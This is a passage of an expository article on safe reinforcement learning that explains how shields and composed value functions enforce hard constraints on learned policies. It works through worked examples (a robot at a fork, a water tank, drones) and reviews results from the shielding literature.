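# Shields and composed value functions as ways to enforce hard constraints on learned policies

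## What makes a constraint on a learned policy hard?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns how to act by trial and error. At each step it observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Training adjusts its behaviour to maximise the total reward. Researchers have used the method to play board games, fly drones and control walking robots.

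Some requirements do not fit into a reward. For example, a delivery drone must stay clear of buildings, however much time a risky shortcut would save. Safe reinforcement learning studies such requirements, called constraints, and offers several ways to enforce them. A shield blocks unsafe actions while the system runs. A composed value function builds the avoidance of danger into the values that determine which actions the system takes. Whether either method can enforce a constraint depends on what the constraint requires, and researchers use the word "constraint" in several senses.

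### The environment, the policy and the temperature

The usual model of an environment is a Markov decision process (MDP). Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, build it from a set of states, a set of actions, a function that gives the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward for each transition. The next state depends only on the present state and action, and the earlier history makes no difference. A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, the probability of each action. The return of a run is the sum of its rewards,

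R = r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A cost is a negative reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return.

A robot stands at a fork in a path. The short route gives a reward of −1 and the long route gives −3. The robot falls with probability p = 0.05 on the short route, while the long route is safe. A fall puts the robot in a failure state, which is a state the constraint forbids, but the reward includes no penalty for falling. The policy with the highest expected return therefore always takes the short route, and the robot falls on 5% of its trips.

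Many algorithms maximise a slightly different quantity, which adds a bonus for keeping the choice of action random. The bonus is the entropy of the policy's choice, which is zero when one action is certain and about 0.69 when two actions are equally likely. A weight α, the temperature, sets how much the bonus counts against the reward. Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, describe the best policy for this objective with three equations. For a finite set of actions they read:

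Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E( V(s′) )

V(s) = α log Σₐ exp( Q(s, a) / α )

π(a | s) = exp( (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / α )

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, including the entropy bonus, and E is the expectation over the next state s′. The soft value function V(s) is the expected return plus the entropy bonus from state s onwards, and it behaves like a smoothed maximum over the actions. The last equation gives the soft-optimal policy, which chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/α), where α is the temperature. As α approaches zero, the smoothed maximum becomes an ordinary maximum and the equations reduce to those of standard reinforcement learning.

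At the fork, with temperature 1 and no discounting, the short route has value −1 and the long route −3. The soft value of the fork is log(e⁻¹ + e⁻³), or about −0.87. The robot takes the short route with probability exp(−1 + 0.87) = 0.88 and falls on 5% of those trips, so it falls on 0.88 × 0.05 = 4.4% of all trips. The average return is −1.24, and an entropy bonus of 0.37 raises it to the soft value of −0.87.

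The temperature doesn't work as a safety control in this example because no setting brings the fall rate below 2.5%. A temperature near zero returns the rate to 5%. At a very high temperature, the robot chooses almost at random between the routes, and the rate approaches 2.5%.

### A price and a limit

The obvious remedy is to penalise falls. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) lists reshaping the reward in this way as one of three approaches to safety, alongside adding a second cost function with its own limit and blocking unsafe actions at run time. If a fall has cost C, the short route has an expected cost of 1 + 0.05C. A robot that minimises expected cost will therefore always take the short route when C is below 40 and always take the long route when C is above 40.

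Now suppose the robot's owner accepts falls on at most 2% of trips. The lowest-cost policy within that limit takes the short route on 40% of trips, at an average cost of 2.2 before any penalty. This policy minimizes cost plus penalty only when C is exactly 40, but at that value every mixture of the two routes has the same total, so no value of C makes it the only optimal policy.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, minimise cos x between 0 and π/2 under the constraint that sin x stays below a set level. The solution lies inside the interval, but a weighted sum of the two functions has its minimum at one end or the other for every weight. That minimum either violates the constraint or satisfies it with far more room than necessary. Even where a suitable weight exists, finding it can take many attempts. In an example they replicate, the goal was to remove half of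 a neural network's parameters, and the search for the right penalty took seven full training runs.

A soft-optimal policy changes smoothly with the penalty C, so some value of C produces a fall rate of 2%. At temperature 1, that value is about 48. But it produces 2% only while everything else stays the same. If a landslide raises the cost of the long route from 3 to 5, the robot with the same penalty takes the short route on 83% of trips and falls on 4.2% of all trips. Under a 2% limit on falls, the robot would still take the short route on 40% of trips, and the average cost would rise to 3.4.

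A hard constraint, unlike a penalty, removes policies from consideration before anyone compares their returns. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) defines the problem as finding the highest expected return among feasible policies, which are those that satisfy the constraint. Ramirez and colleagues write that in constrained problems generally, a solution that violates the constraints is inadmissible whatever its score. They do not object to penalties for soft preferences, and they concede that constrained problems can be hard to solve.

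A large enough penalty can sometimes replace a hard constraint. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr et al., 2025) considers environments without randomness and cites an earlier result that, when the objective has no entropy bonus, every penalty above some finite threshold leads to the same optimal policies as the constraint. With the bonus, the equivalence fails because the soft-optimal policy weights actions by exponentials, which are never zero, so every action keeps some probability under any finite penalty. For example, if the penalty at the fork is 200, the robot still takes the short route about once in 3,000 trips.

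*CSPO* (2026), a paper on constrained policy optimisation, notes in an appendix that large penalty coefficients can also make training noisier and the resulting behaviour overly cautious. With a smooth penalty, the penalised problem typically matches the constrained one exactly only as the coefficient goes to infinity.

### Three kinds of promise

A limit on policies still leaves open what exactly it limits. Write F for the set of failure states. The strictest version is an absolute guarantee that failure never happens:

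P( no state of the run lies in F ) = 1

At the fork, only the long route satisfies this constraint. Könighofer and colleagues obtain guarantees of this kind by treating the environment as an opponent that may produce any outcome the model allows, however unlikely. This requirement is often too strict. For example, no policy can guarantee that a drone will avoid another aircraft that flies erratically, so the constraint cannot be enforced.

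A probability bound is more modest. It requires that failure within h steps has probability at most ε:

P( some state in the first h steps lies in F ) ≤ ε

With ε = 0.02 for each trip, the robot may take the short route on up to 40% of its trips. The horizon h matters as much as ε, because a risk of 0.1% per step comes to 2% over 20 steps and more than 99% over 5,000. Könighofer and colleagues therefore tie the horizon to something practical, such as mission length or expected battery life.

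The third promise is an expected-cost budget. Each step has a safety cost c, and the average total must stay below a limit d:

E( c₀ + γ c₁ + γ² c₂ + … ) ≤ d

Wachi and colleagues count this among the most popular formulations, because a safety cost has the same mathematical form as a reward and the same algorithms can handle both. The budget restricts which policies are allowed, but it limits the average cost over runs, which is loosely related to the probability of failure.

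If c is 1 in a failure state and 0 elsewhere, and there is no discounting, the total cost is the number of steps spent in failure. The probability of at least one such step is at most the expected number of them, so a budget of 0.02 on expected total cost keeps the failure probability at or below 0.02. A policy can meet that limit on failure probability and still exceed the budget. For example, a robot that falls on 1% of trips and then lies on the ground for 100 steps has a failure probability of 0.01 but an expected cost of 1.

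If costs are discounted, meeting the budget no longer guarantees that the probability of failure is within it. With γ = 0.9, a failure at step 50 adds only about 0.005 to the discounted cost, so a policy that enters a failure state once on every trip, always at step 50, would meet the budget of 0.02. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) also note in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a budget can imply a probability bound if the cost is chosen suitably, but that the two formulations are not equivalent.

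Definitions of "hard" vary. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) reserves the word for absolute guarantees. It calls a probability bound a probabilistic constraint, and places expected-cost budgets with penalties in its weakest class, where the system is only encouraged to be safe. A slightly wider definition is more useful for comparing shields with value functions, because an absolute guarantee is often impossible in a random environment. Under this definition, a hard constraint requires that the system never enter a failure state, or enter one with at most a stated probability, no matter how much reward it loses. An expected-cost budget does not qualify on its own. Stricter constraints usually reduce performance, as Wachi and colleagues observe, so the choice between them should depend on how serious a failure would be.

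It also matters when the constraint applies. Wachi and colleagues distinguish between algorithms that meet the required level of safety only after training has converged and algorithms that also meet it during training. A robot that can learn about falls only by falling will break the constraint during training, however good its final policy is.

### Why the constraint concerns future states

Alshiekh and colleagues use the example of a car heading for a cliff. If the car travels at 20 metres per second on a road too narrow to turn on, and its brakes slow it by 5 metres per second every second, it needs 40 metres to stop. At 30 metres from the edge, the car is still on solid ground and nothing has gone wrong that a sensor could detect. But even with full braking from that point, it goes over the edge two seconds later at 10 metres per second. A rule that forbids only the last step before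 the fall therefore comes too late. The constraint has to exclude every combination of speed and distance from which the car can no longer stop.

The combinations that remain form the winning region, the set of states from which failure can still be avoided for ever. Alshiekh and colleagues take the term from game theory, where it means the states from which the system can win against every move of the environment. Control theorists call the corresponding set the viability kernel, and Massiani and colleagues define it as the states from which some policy avoids failure at all times with probability one. Even a small probability of failure violates this condition, so the policy must rule out failures caused by chance as strictly as those an opponent could force. At the fork, the robot is in the winning region because it can still take the long route. Once it sets off on the short route, which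 has a 5% risk of a fall, it is outside the winning region.

From every state in the winning region, at least one action keeps the system inside the region, whatever the environment does. A requirement about the entire future can therefore be enforced by checking one step ahead and allowing an action only if every possible next state is in the region. An algorithm can find the region by working backwards from the failure states.

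Failure states can also express requirements that depend on what happened earlier. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a valve that, once open, must stay open for at least three seconds. Adding a timer to the state lets an early closing be marked as a failure state. Failure states cannot express a requirement such as "the drone eventually reaches its destination", because no finite stretch of flight can prove that the drone has broken it.

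### Where the two methods act

A shield acts at run time, between the policy and the environment. An algorithm computes it from a model of the environment, usually in advance. A pre-shield gives the policy a list of allowed actions, and a post-shield checks the policy's chosen action and replaces it if it is unsafe. If the robot at the fork must never fall, the shield blocks the short route, whatever value the policy gives it. A composed value function changes the action values before the policy chooses. Training with a penalty on failure states produces an avoidance term, which a fixed rule combines with the value functions of tasks already learned. The formula for the soft-optimal policy turns the result into action probabilities without new training. At the fork, the avoidance term lowers the value of the short route, so the robot takes it less often, but nothing checks the robot's choice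 before it acts.

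## How does a shield keep a policy out of failure states?

A shield uses a table that lists, for each state, the actions that cannot make failure unavoidable. An algorithm fills in this table before the policy runs. Alshiekh and colleagues compute it from a safety specification, which defines failure, and an abstraction, which is a simplified model of what the environment can do. Neither depends on the reward, so one table can serve many tasks in the same environment.

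Their running example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. A policy controls the inflow valve and must learn to use as little heating energy as possible. The inflow is between 1 and 2 litres per second when the valve is open and zero when it is closed. The outflow is always between 0 and 1 litre per second. The tank must never run dry or overflow, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. Nobody knows in advance how energy use depends on the water level, but the shield works without that information.

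### From a specification to a game

The authors write the specification in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. The operator G means "at every step from now on" and X means "at the next step". With ∧ for "and" and → for "implies", the tank's specification reads:

G(level > 0) ∧ G(level < 100)

∧ G( (open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close) )

∧ G( (close ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open) )

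The second line requires a valve that is open now and closed at the next step to stay closed for two more steps after that. The third line is the same rule for opening.

A known algorithm translates such a formula into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads a run one step at a time. The automaton enters an error state as soon as the run violates the formula. For the valve rule, it only has to track the current setting and whether that setting has lasted one second, two seconds, or longer, which takes six states plus the error state.

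A shield also needs memory to enforce limits on speed or acceleration, because neither can be determined from a single position. In *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026) compute shields directly from limits on speed, acceleration and higher derivatives of position. They prove that a shield must store the last k states to enforce a limit on the k-th derivative, which means one state for speed and two for acceleration.

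The other half of the model is the abstraction. For each state s and action a, it gives a set T(s, a) of states that could come next. In the tank, the level changes by 0 to +2 litres each second when the valve is open and by −1 to 0 when it is closed. The abstraction must be conservative, which means that it permits every sequence of events the real environment can produce, though it may also permit sequences that never happen. It needs no probabilities, and it can be finite even when the real environment has infinitely many states.

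Combining the automaton with the abstraction gives a safety game between the system and the environment. The system picks an action, the environment picks any outcome the abstraction permits, and the system wins if the game never reaches the error state. For the tank, the combined game has 602 states. Könighofer and colleagues obtain the same kind of game directly from an MDP by deleting the probabilities and letting the environment choose among the outcomes. A gust of wind with a probability of one in a million then counts the same as one that blows half the time.

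The game also needs a rule for events that the abstraction excludes, such as a tank filling by 5 litres in a second. Alshiekh and colleagues send the game to a "paradise state", where the system has permanently won. Without this rule, the environment could win by making moves the abstraction excludes, and no useful shield would exist. The rule also means that the shield gives no protection once the real system behaves in a way the abstraction excludes.

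### Working backwards from failure

To solve the game, an algorithm starts from the set F of failure states and repeatedly adds the states from which the system can no longer escape:

D₀ = F

Dₙ₊₁ = Dₙ ∪ { s : for every action a, some state in T(s, a) lies in Dₙ }

The set Dₙ holds the states from which the environment can force a failure within n steps. The algorithm stops at a fixpoint, when another round adds no new states. The remaining states form the winning region W. The algorithm always stops because the number of states is finite, and Könighofer and colleagues note that its running time grows linearly with the size of the game.

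For example, at the tank's upper limit, with levels in whole litres, failure means a level of 100. In the first round, the algorithm adds the states in which the valve has been open for two seconds and the level is 98 or more. The valve has to stay open for a third second, because closing it early would also be a failure, and the level can rise by 2 litres in that second. The second round adds the states in which the valve has been open for one second and the level is 96 or more, since the level could reach 98 a second later.

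Opening a closed valve at 94 litres can lead to one of these states, so the action "open" is unsafe at 94 litres and above. The state with 94 litres and a closed valve is still in the winning region because the valve can stay closed. By the same reasoning, closing the valve is unsafe below 4 litres. Both results match the shield that Alshiekh and colleagues describe, which prevents the valve from opening above 93 litres and, when the level gets too low, keeps it open until the level reaches 4 litres.

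The last step is to write down the table. An action is allowed if every outcome the abstraction permits lies in the winning region:

allowed(s) = { a : T(s, a) ⊆ W }

### The guarantee and its condition

A shield guarantees that no game state it tracks during a run lies in F, provided that the first state lies in W, every real transition is one the abstraction permits, and the system carries out only actions from the table.

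The proof is by induction. Suppose that sₜ lies in W. At least one action is allowed there, because otherwise every action would have a permitted outcome outside W and the algorithm would have added sₜ to the dangerous states. Whichever allowed action the system takes, all permitted outcomes lie in W. The real outcome is one of them, so sₜ₊₁ lies in W. The run starts in W, so it stays there, and W contains no failure states.

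This argument doesn't depend on the probabilities or the policy. The guarantee therefore holds from the first step of training onward, even if the policy acts at random or somebody has tampered with it, as long as the shield has final control over which actions are taken.

The proof depends mostly on the condition on transitions. If a real transition falls outside the abstraction, the proof fails at that step, and a later section examines what happens then. The shield also needs the current state. Könighofer and colleagues point out that a shield can keep a system out of a state marked "collision" but cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly. A known delay in observation is easier to handle. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis on autonomous systems, describes a method that computes which states the system could have reached since the last observation and allows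 only the actions that are safe in all of them.

### Minimum interference

A shield that allowed only one safe action in each state would satisfy the theorem, but it would leave the policy nothing to learn. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore also require minimum interference, which means the shield should block an action only if allowing it could endanger safety.

The table above meets this requirement. A blocked action has at least one permitted outcome outside W, from which the environment can force a failure. To make this precise, the paper constructs a second MDP that fits the same abstraction and history and gives every permitted outcome a positive probability. In that MDP, the blocked action leads to failure with positive probability, whatever the policy does afterwards. A shield built only from the abstraction cannot distinguish this MDP from the original, so it has to block the action.

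The shield therefore interferes only as much as the abstraction requires. If the tank's inflow never exceeded 1 litre per second in practice, opening the valve at 95 litres would be harmless, but the shield would still block it because the abstraction allows for an inflow of 2 litres per second. A more precise abstraction makes the shield less restrictive but takes more work to build.

*Towards Responsible AI* proves that the table of allowed actions is the only minimal shield for a given safety game. It also shows why this result is limited to safety requirements. Suppose a system has two actions, a and b, and must choose a at least once. A shield that never intervenes is incorrect because a policy might choose b forever. A shield that eventually forces a will sometimes override a policy that would have chosen a on the next step. Waiting one more step would have avoided that interference,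 and this is true however long the shield waits, so no shield is minimal.

### Before or after the policy's choice

The same table gives both a pre-shield and a post-shield. A pre-shield passes on the list allowed(s). A post-shield takes the policy's choice a and carries out

g(s, a) = a, if a is in allowed(s)

g(s, a) = a′, otherwise

where a′ is a safe replacement. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (2023) lists the choice of a concrete replacement for every unsafe action as a separate step in building a post-shield. The theorem does not depend on this choice, since any allowed action will do.

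Könighofer and colleagues note that common algorithms such as proximal policy optimisation and deep Q-learning have "masked" versions that accept a list of forbidden actions, which makes a pre-shield simple to add. Where no such version exists, a post-shield is usually easier because it only overwrites the policy's output. It even works with a policy already trained without a shield.

When a post-shield replaces an action during training, it is unclear which action should get credit for the reward. For example, suppose the policy proposes opening the valve at 95 litres, but the shield keeps it closed and the system receives a reward of 2. Alshiekh and colleagues consider two ways to update the value of "open". The learner can assign it a punishment, so that it learns to avoid the action without ever overfilling the tank. Alternatively, it can assign the reward of 2, but then the final policy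 may keep proposing "open" and rely on the shield to correct it. The shield has to stay in place after training in both cases, because even the punishment does not guarantee that the final policy will avoid unsafe actions. Könighofer and colleagues recommend crediting the reward to the action the system carried out. Replacing actions can also slow learning, which a later section discusses.

The policy can also submit a ranking of several actions instead of one. The post-shield then carries out the highest-ranked safe action and chooses its own replacement only if every ranked action is unsafe. This preserves more of the policy's preferences, and the learner can update the values of several actions after a single step.

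### Why learning still converges

Some learning algorithms come with a proof that they eventually find the best policy in any MDP, given enough experience. The proof would not carry over if the shield made the environment behave differently from one day to the next. A fixed shield doesn't cause this problem, because the environment and the shield together form another MDP. If P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving from s to s′ after action a, the new transition probabilities are

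P′(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, a), for a in allowed(s), with a pre-shield

P′(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, g(s, a)), for every a, with a post-shield

A pre-shield removes the unsafe actions and leaves the others unchanged. A post-shield keeps all the actions but gives each unsafe one the same effect as the action that replaces it. In both cases the next state still depends only on the current state and action, so the shielded environment is still an MDP. An algorithm that converges to an optimal policy on every MDP will therefore find the best policy the shield allows, though that policy may get less reward than the best policy without a shield.

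Alshiekh and colleagues set two conditions. The replacement rule must not change over time, though it may choose at random with fixed probabilities. The learner must also see the shield's state as well as the environment's. In the tank, the level alone does not reveal how long the valve has been open, so a learner that saw only the level would find that the same action sometimes works and sometimes doesn't. The second condition is unnecessary when the shield needs no memory, as with a simple rule against hitting walls in a fully visible grid.

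The argument only extends an existing convergence proof to learning with a shield. Deep reinforcement learning, which stores values in a neural network, has no general convergence guarantee with or without a shield.

### What the experiments found

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in five simulated settings. Two were grid worlds in which a robot had to visit coloured regions in a fixed order. In the 9-by-9 grid, it had to avoid walls and could not stay on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps. In the 15-by-9 grid, it also had to avoid an opponent that circled the centre. On an ordinary desktop computer, computing the shield took 2 seconds for the first grid and 0.6 seconds for the second. Only the unshielded learners received negative rewards, which in these grids came from safety violations. The shielded learners also tended to learn faster.

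In the larger grid, a post-shielded learner found the optimal path when it ranked three actions and received no punishment for corrected ones. Learners that submitted a single action, or that received punishments, settled on worse paths. In the smaller grid, an unshielded learner with a large penalty for unsafe actions never earned as much reward as the other two versions tested.

In the third setting, a simulated car learned to drive clockwise around a block in a 480-by-480-pixel area. It moved 3 pixels per step and could turn by at most 7.5 degrees. The shield's only input was which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall, and computing the shield took 2 seconds. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded car, which was still crashing at the end of the simulation.

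The other tests used the water tank and *Seaquest*, an Atari game in which a submarine collects divers. The tank's shield took less than a second to compute. Learners found an optimal policy for the tank with or without the shield, but much sooner with it. In *Seaquest*, the shield made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out and stopped it from surfacing too early without divers. The score was about the same with and without the shield, and the shielded learner broke neither rule. The learner's only input was the screen, but the shield read depth and oxygen directly from the simulator, so the test did not show whether a shield could work from images alone.

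No violations occurred in these tests, which is expected from the theorem because the researchers built or had full access to every environment. In the grid worlds, the abstraction was exact. The results are more informative about learning, which a shield usually sped up and at worst left unchanged in these small settings, provided that the designers chose the updates well.

Könighofer and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2025 with a more hostile environment. A learner controlled a drone that had to deliver a package in a grid of buildings while a second drone flew nearby. The second drone was modelled as an opponent that tried to cause a collision, so the guarantee covered any path it could take within the model. The learner received a reward for reaching the target, a penalty for a collision and a small penalty for each step. Both versions used masked proximal policy optimisation,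 and the shielded one had a pre-shield.

Könighofer and colleagues plotted the average of five runs over 120,000 time steps. The shielded learner never collided, while the unshielded learner kept committing violations until it learned to avoid the other drone. Both reached a similar final reward, but the shielded learner got there in a fraction of the time because the shield already handled the hard part of the task, avoiding the second drone. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar result in another grid world, where a learner with a shield that tolerated no risk quickly found the goal and consistently avoided an adversary.

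### The fork under a shield

Suppose the short route at the fork from the previous section has probability p of a fall. In the first round, the algorithm adds the state "on the short route" because it can lead to a fall. In the second round, it checks the fork and adds nothing, because the long route leads only to safe states, so it stops. The fork's list of allowed actions contains only the long route.

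The shield blocks the short route whenever p is above zero, whether p is 0.05 or 0.000001. A robot that would otherwise always take the short route gives up 2 units of reward on every trip. At p = 0.000001, that is two million units of reward for each fall prevented. The temperature no longer matters, since a soft-optimal policy with only one available action takes it with probability 1.

If a loose stone also gives the long route a tiny risk of a fall, the first round adds both routes and the second round adds the fork. The robot then starts outside the winning region with no allowed actions, so no shield can give an absolute guarantee. In such cases, Könighofer and colleagues advise lowering the safety requirement to accept a stated probability of failure.

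## What can a shield promise when the environment is random?

At the fork, one loose stone on the long route left an absolute shield with no action to allow. Such small risks are almost everywhere in a random environment, because motors stall, sensors drop readings and wind gusts. Könighofer and colleagues cite sensors and actuators that rarely fail but can cause a catastrophe when they do. A model that leaves out these faults is too optimistic, but one that assumes the parts always fail is too pessimistic to give a useful shield.

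The alternative is to keep the probabilities in the model and tolerate small risks. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) introduced probabilistic shields, which allow an action only if the lowest achievable probability of later failure stays below a threshold.

### Calculating the least risk

Let xₕ(s) be the lowest probability of failure within h steps that any policy can achieve from state s. For a failure state it is 1, whatever the horizon h. For every other state x₀(s) is 0, and longer horizons follow from shorter ones:

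xₕ(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) xₕ₋₁(s′), summed over all next states s′

xₕ(s) = minₐ xₕ(s, a)

The first line gives the risk of taking action a now and acting as safely as possible afterwards. The second picks the safest action. This is a dynamic program, a calculation that solves a long problem by reusing the answers to shorter ones, and its running time grows linearly with the number of states, actions and steps. The shield then compares each action's risk with a threshold ε:

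allowed(s) = { a : xₕ(s, a) ≤ ε }

If no action passes the shield's check, the shield needs a fallback. Könighofer and colleagues suggest either a fixed emergency action, such as braking or landing, or the safest action available.

Suppose a drone hovers next to a wall. Each step north along the wall carries a 5% chance that the wind pushes the drone into the wall, while a step west takes it safely into open air, where it cannot crash. With a horizon of one step, the risk of going north is 0.05. With two steps, it is 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0 = 0.05, because a drone that survives the first step can still turn west. The result is the same for every longer horizon, so a shield with ε = 0.05 always allows north.

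With a second wall on the other side, the drone has to fly between the two walls for the whole trip. Its lowest possible risk over h steps is then 1 − 0.95ʰ, which is 5% for one step and 64% for twenty.

### Why the horizon is finite

Between the walls, the risk approaches 1 as the horizon grows, and a smaller risk per step only delays this. With an infinite horizon, the minimum risk of every action would be 1, so any threshold below 1 would block them all.

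The only exceptions are states from which the system has some chance of reaching a state with no risk. These risk-free states make up the winning region of the absolute shield, so a probabilistic shield with an infinite horizon still depends on that region. Könighofer and colleagues call such a shield almost as conservative as an absolute one, and for this reason they recommend a finite horizon. Jansen and colleagues add that errors in a learned model accumulate over longer horizons.

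A horizon that is too short misses dangers that are already unavoidable. For example, the car 30 metres from the cliff can no longer stop, but it will not reach the edge within a second, so a shield with a one-second horizon would calculate a risk of zero and let it accelerate.

### What the first probabilistic shields achieved

The rule of Jansen and colleagues differs from the fixed threshold above. It compares each action with the safest one in the same state and uses a parameter δ between 0 and 1:

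allowed(s) = { a : δ · xₕ(s, a) ≤ xₕ(s) }

With δ = 0.5, an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one. With δ = 1, only the safest actions remain, and with δ = 0 the shield blocks nothing. The safest action always passes, so the policy always has an action available. But the rule sets no absolute limit on risk. If the safest action has a 40% chance of failure, δ = 0.5 also allows one with an 80% chance. At the fork, where the long route has no risk, any δ above zero blocks the short route, just as an absolute shield does.

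The researchers tested the rule on *Pac-Man*, an arcade game in which the player collects dots in a maze while ghosts chase him. They learned a model of the ghosts' movements in small mazes and computed shields with a horizon of ten steps. In the smallest maze, with one ghost, the learner won 4% of games during 300 training episodes without a shield and 84% with one. With two ghosts, the shield raised the share from 4% to 40%, and with three, from 1% to 7%. In the largest maze, with four ghosts, the learner won no games with or without a shield, but the shield raised its average score from −129 to 340.

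A game ends when the player has collected every dot or a ghost catches him. Even with a shield, the player was caught in about 16% of games against one ghost and 93% against three. Jansen and colleagues explain that a ten-step horizon is too short to keep three or four ghosts from encircling the player. In a second test, a forklift had to collect packages in a warehouse without colliding with other forklifts. Shielding its decisions at the eight crossings nearest the exit raised its success rate from 16% to 71%.

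In 2025, Könighofer and colleagues tested the fixed threshold with a drone that had to deliver a package without hitting a building. Each grid cell had its own wind direction, and the wind displaced the drone with 5% probability. Over a horizon of 20 steps, they compared thresholds of 0, 0.03 and 0.05 with an unshielded learner.

The unshielded drone learned the shortest and narrowest path, which had a relatively high risk of a crash. With a risk threshold of ε = 0.03 or 0.05, the drone still flew between the buildings but kept slightly further from them. With ε = 0, it flew all the way around a building and ended with a lower reward. Lower thresholds led to fewer crashes during training. Drones trained with ε = 0.03 or 0.05 learned faster and earned more reward than the unshielded drone or the one with ε = 0. In this test, tolerating a small risk recovered most of the performance lost under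 an absolute shield, but allowed some crashes.

### Shields computed during operation

A shield computed in advance needs a risk value for every action in every state, and the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe them. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2020) proposes calculating the values only when the system needs them. For example, a service robot driving down a corridor makes no decision until it reaches the next crossing. During the drive, the shield builds a small MDP of everything that could happen up to a few steps beyond that crossing, including other robots' possible movements. It then computes the risk of each possible turn and blocks the riskiest ones when the robot arrives.

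This approach suits large or changing environments, but *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) describes several limits. The calculation has no guaranteed maximum duration, so the robot must be able to wait if the result is late. If the robot has to decide at every step, there is almost no time to calculate and the small MDP becomes large. The horizon is finite, so the robot can still reach a state in which every action is dangerous. The paper recommends a horizon longer than the number of steps between any two neighbouring decision points.

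The 2022 paper also examined what policies learn behind such a shield, using a two-player version of the computer game *Snake*. The shield improved performance during training in every case. In most experiments, however, the final policies of learners trained with the shield behaved less safely than those of learners trained without one, probably because a learner that never experiences a collision gets no evidence that collisions are bad. Penalizing blocked actions did not solve the problem. The paper concludes that the shield has to stay in place after training, as an absolute shield does.

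### A limit on each decision does not limit the whole run

The 2025 review by Könighofer and colleagues illustrates a deeper weakness with a chain of states from S0 to S4. In each of the first four states, action A always moves the system safely to the next state, while action B does so with probability 0.9 and otherwise fails. The probability of failure within four steps must not exceed 0.1, so a policy may take B at most once.

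A shield with ε = 0.1 allows B in S0, because the policy can take A from then on and keep the total risk at 0.1. If the system survives and reaches S1, the shield allows B again, because its calculation no longer counts the risk taken in S0. The same happens in the remaining states, so a policy can take B all four times and fail with probability 1 − 0.9⁴ = 0.34, more than three times the limit. Each check is correct, because the policy could stay within the limit by taking A afterwards, but the shield never requires it to take A.

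The same thing happens at the fork. With ε = 0.10, the shield always allows the short route, because the route's 5% risk of a fall is below the threshold. If the robot takes it on 20 trips, the chance of at least one fall is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The robot meets the owner's 10% limit if the limit applies to each trip separately, but exceeds it by a factor of six if it applies to all 20 trips together.

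One answer is to lower the threshold. As long as some action always passes, the chance of failing at each step of the chain is at most ε, so the chance of failing within four steps is at most 4ε. Setting ε = 0.025 therefore meets the limit of 0.1. But this threshold blocks B everywhere, even for a policy that would take it only once. According to the review, shields this strict often block every action in a state even when safe policies exist.

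Jansen and colleagues also considered using the highest risk that any later behaviour could produce instead of the lowest. The bound then holds whatever the policy does next. In the chain, however, even A in S0 has a worst-case risk of 0.271, because the policy could take B in each of the three remaining states. The shield would therefore block both actions at the first step.

### Why no shield can have both

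The shield in the previous section guaranteed absolute safety and blocked actions only when necessary. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that when the limit on the failure probability is strictly between 0 and 1, a shield cannot, in general, both make every policy respect the limit and leave unchanged every policy that already does. The proof uses an MDP with only five states.

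Suppose a coin toss sends a robot into a left room or a right room. Each room has one safe door and one door that always leads to failure. The failure probability must not exceed 50%. A policy that uses the bad door only in the left room fails half the time, which is acceptable, and so does a policy that uses it only in the right room. A policy that uses it in both rooms always fails.

Suppose the robot is in the left room and chooses the bad door. Whether this is acceptable depends on what the robot would have done in the right room, which the shield cannot observe because the toss sent the robot left. A shield that allows the bad door in both rooms lets through a policy that always fails, while one that blocks it in either room interferes with a policy that was within the limit. No calculation can fix this, because the bound covers all the runs that could have happened and the shield observes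 only one.

A designer therefore has to choose between a shield that sometimes lets the total risk exceed the limit and one that sometimes blocks acceptable behaviour, and a hard constraint requires the second.

### Remembering the risk already taken

Permissive policies, an older way to keep the bound, specify a set of allowed actions chosen so that any behaviour within the set respects the limit on the whole run. In the chain, one such policy could allow B only in S0. Another could allow B in a later state if the system had not taken it before.

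The review describes this approach as conservative and hard to compute, and notes that it blocks actions because of earlier risks even when those risks did no harm. But a bound on the failure probability of the whole run has to count those risks. A policy that takes B in S0 and again in S1 fails with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, and the 0.1 from S0 is part of that total even though most runs get through S0 safely.

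Heck and colleagues turn this bookkeeping into two simple shields. The first adds up the extra risk the policy has taken along the current run:

R = Σ Pₜ · ( x(sₜ, aₜ) − x(sₜ) ), summed over all steps t so far

Pₜ is the probability that the run reaches this point, given the policy's choices, and x is the least probability of eventual failure. The shield permits a choice while R stays within the margin between the limit and the least risk at the start. In the chain, B in S0 uses 0.1, which is the whole margin, and B in S1 would bring the total to 0.19, so the shield blocks it. The shield is exact here because the chain has only one path on which the system survives. It fails in the two rooms, because choosing the bad door uses 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 in either room and fits within the margin each time. This optimistic shield leaves every acceptable policy unchanged, but it does not guarantee the limit.

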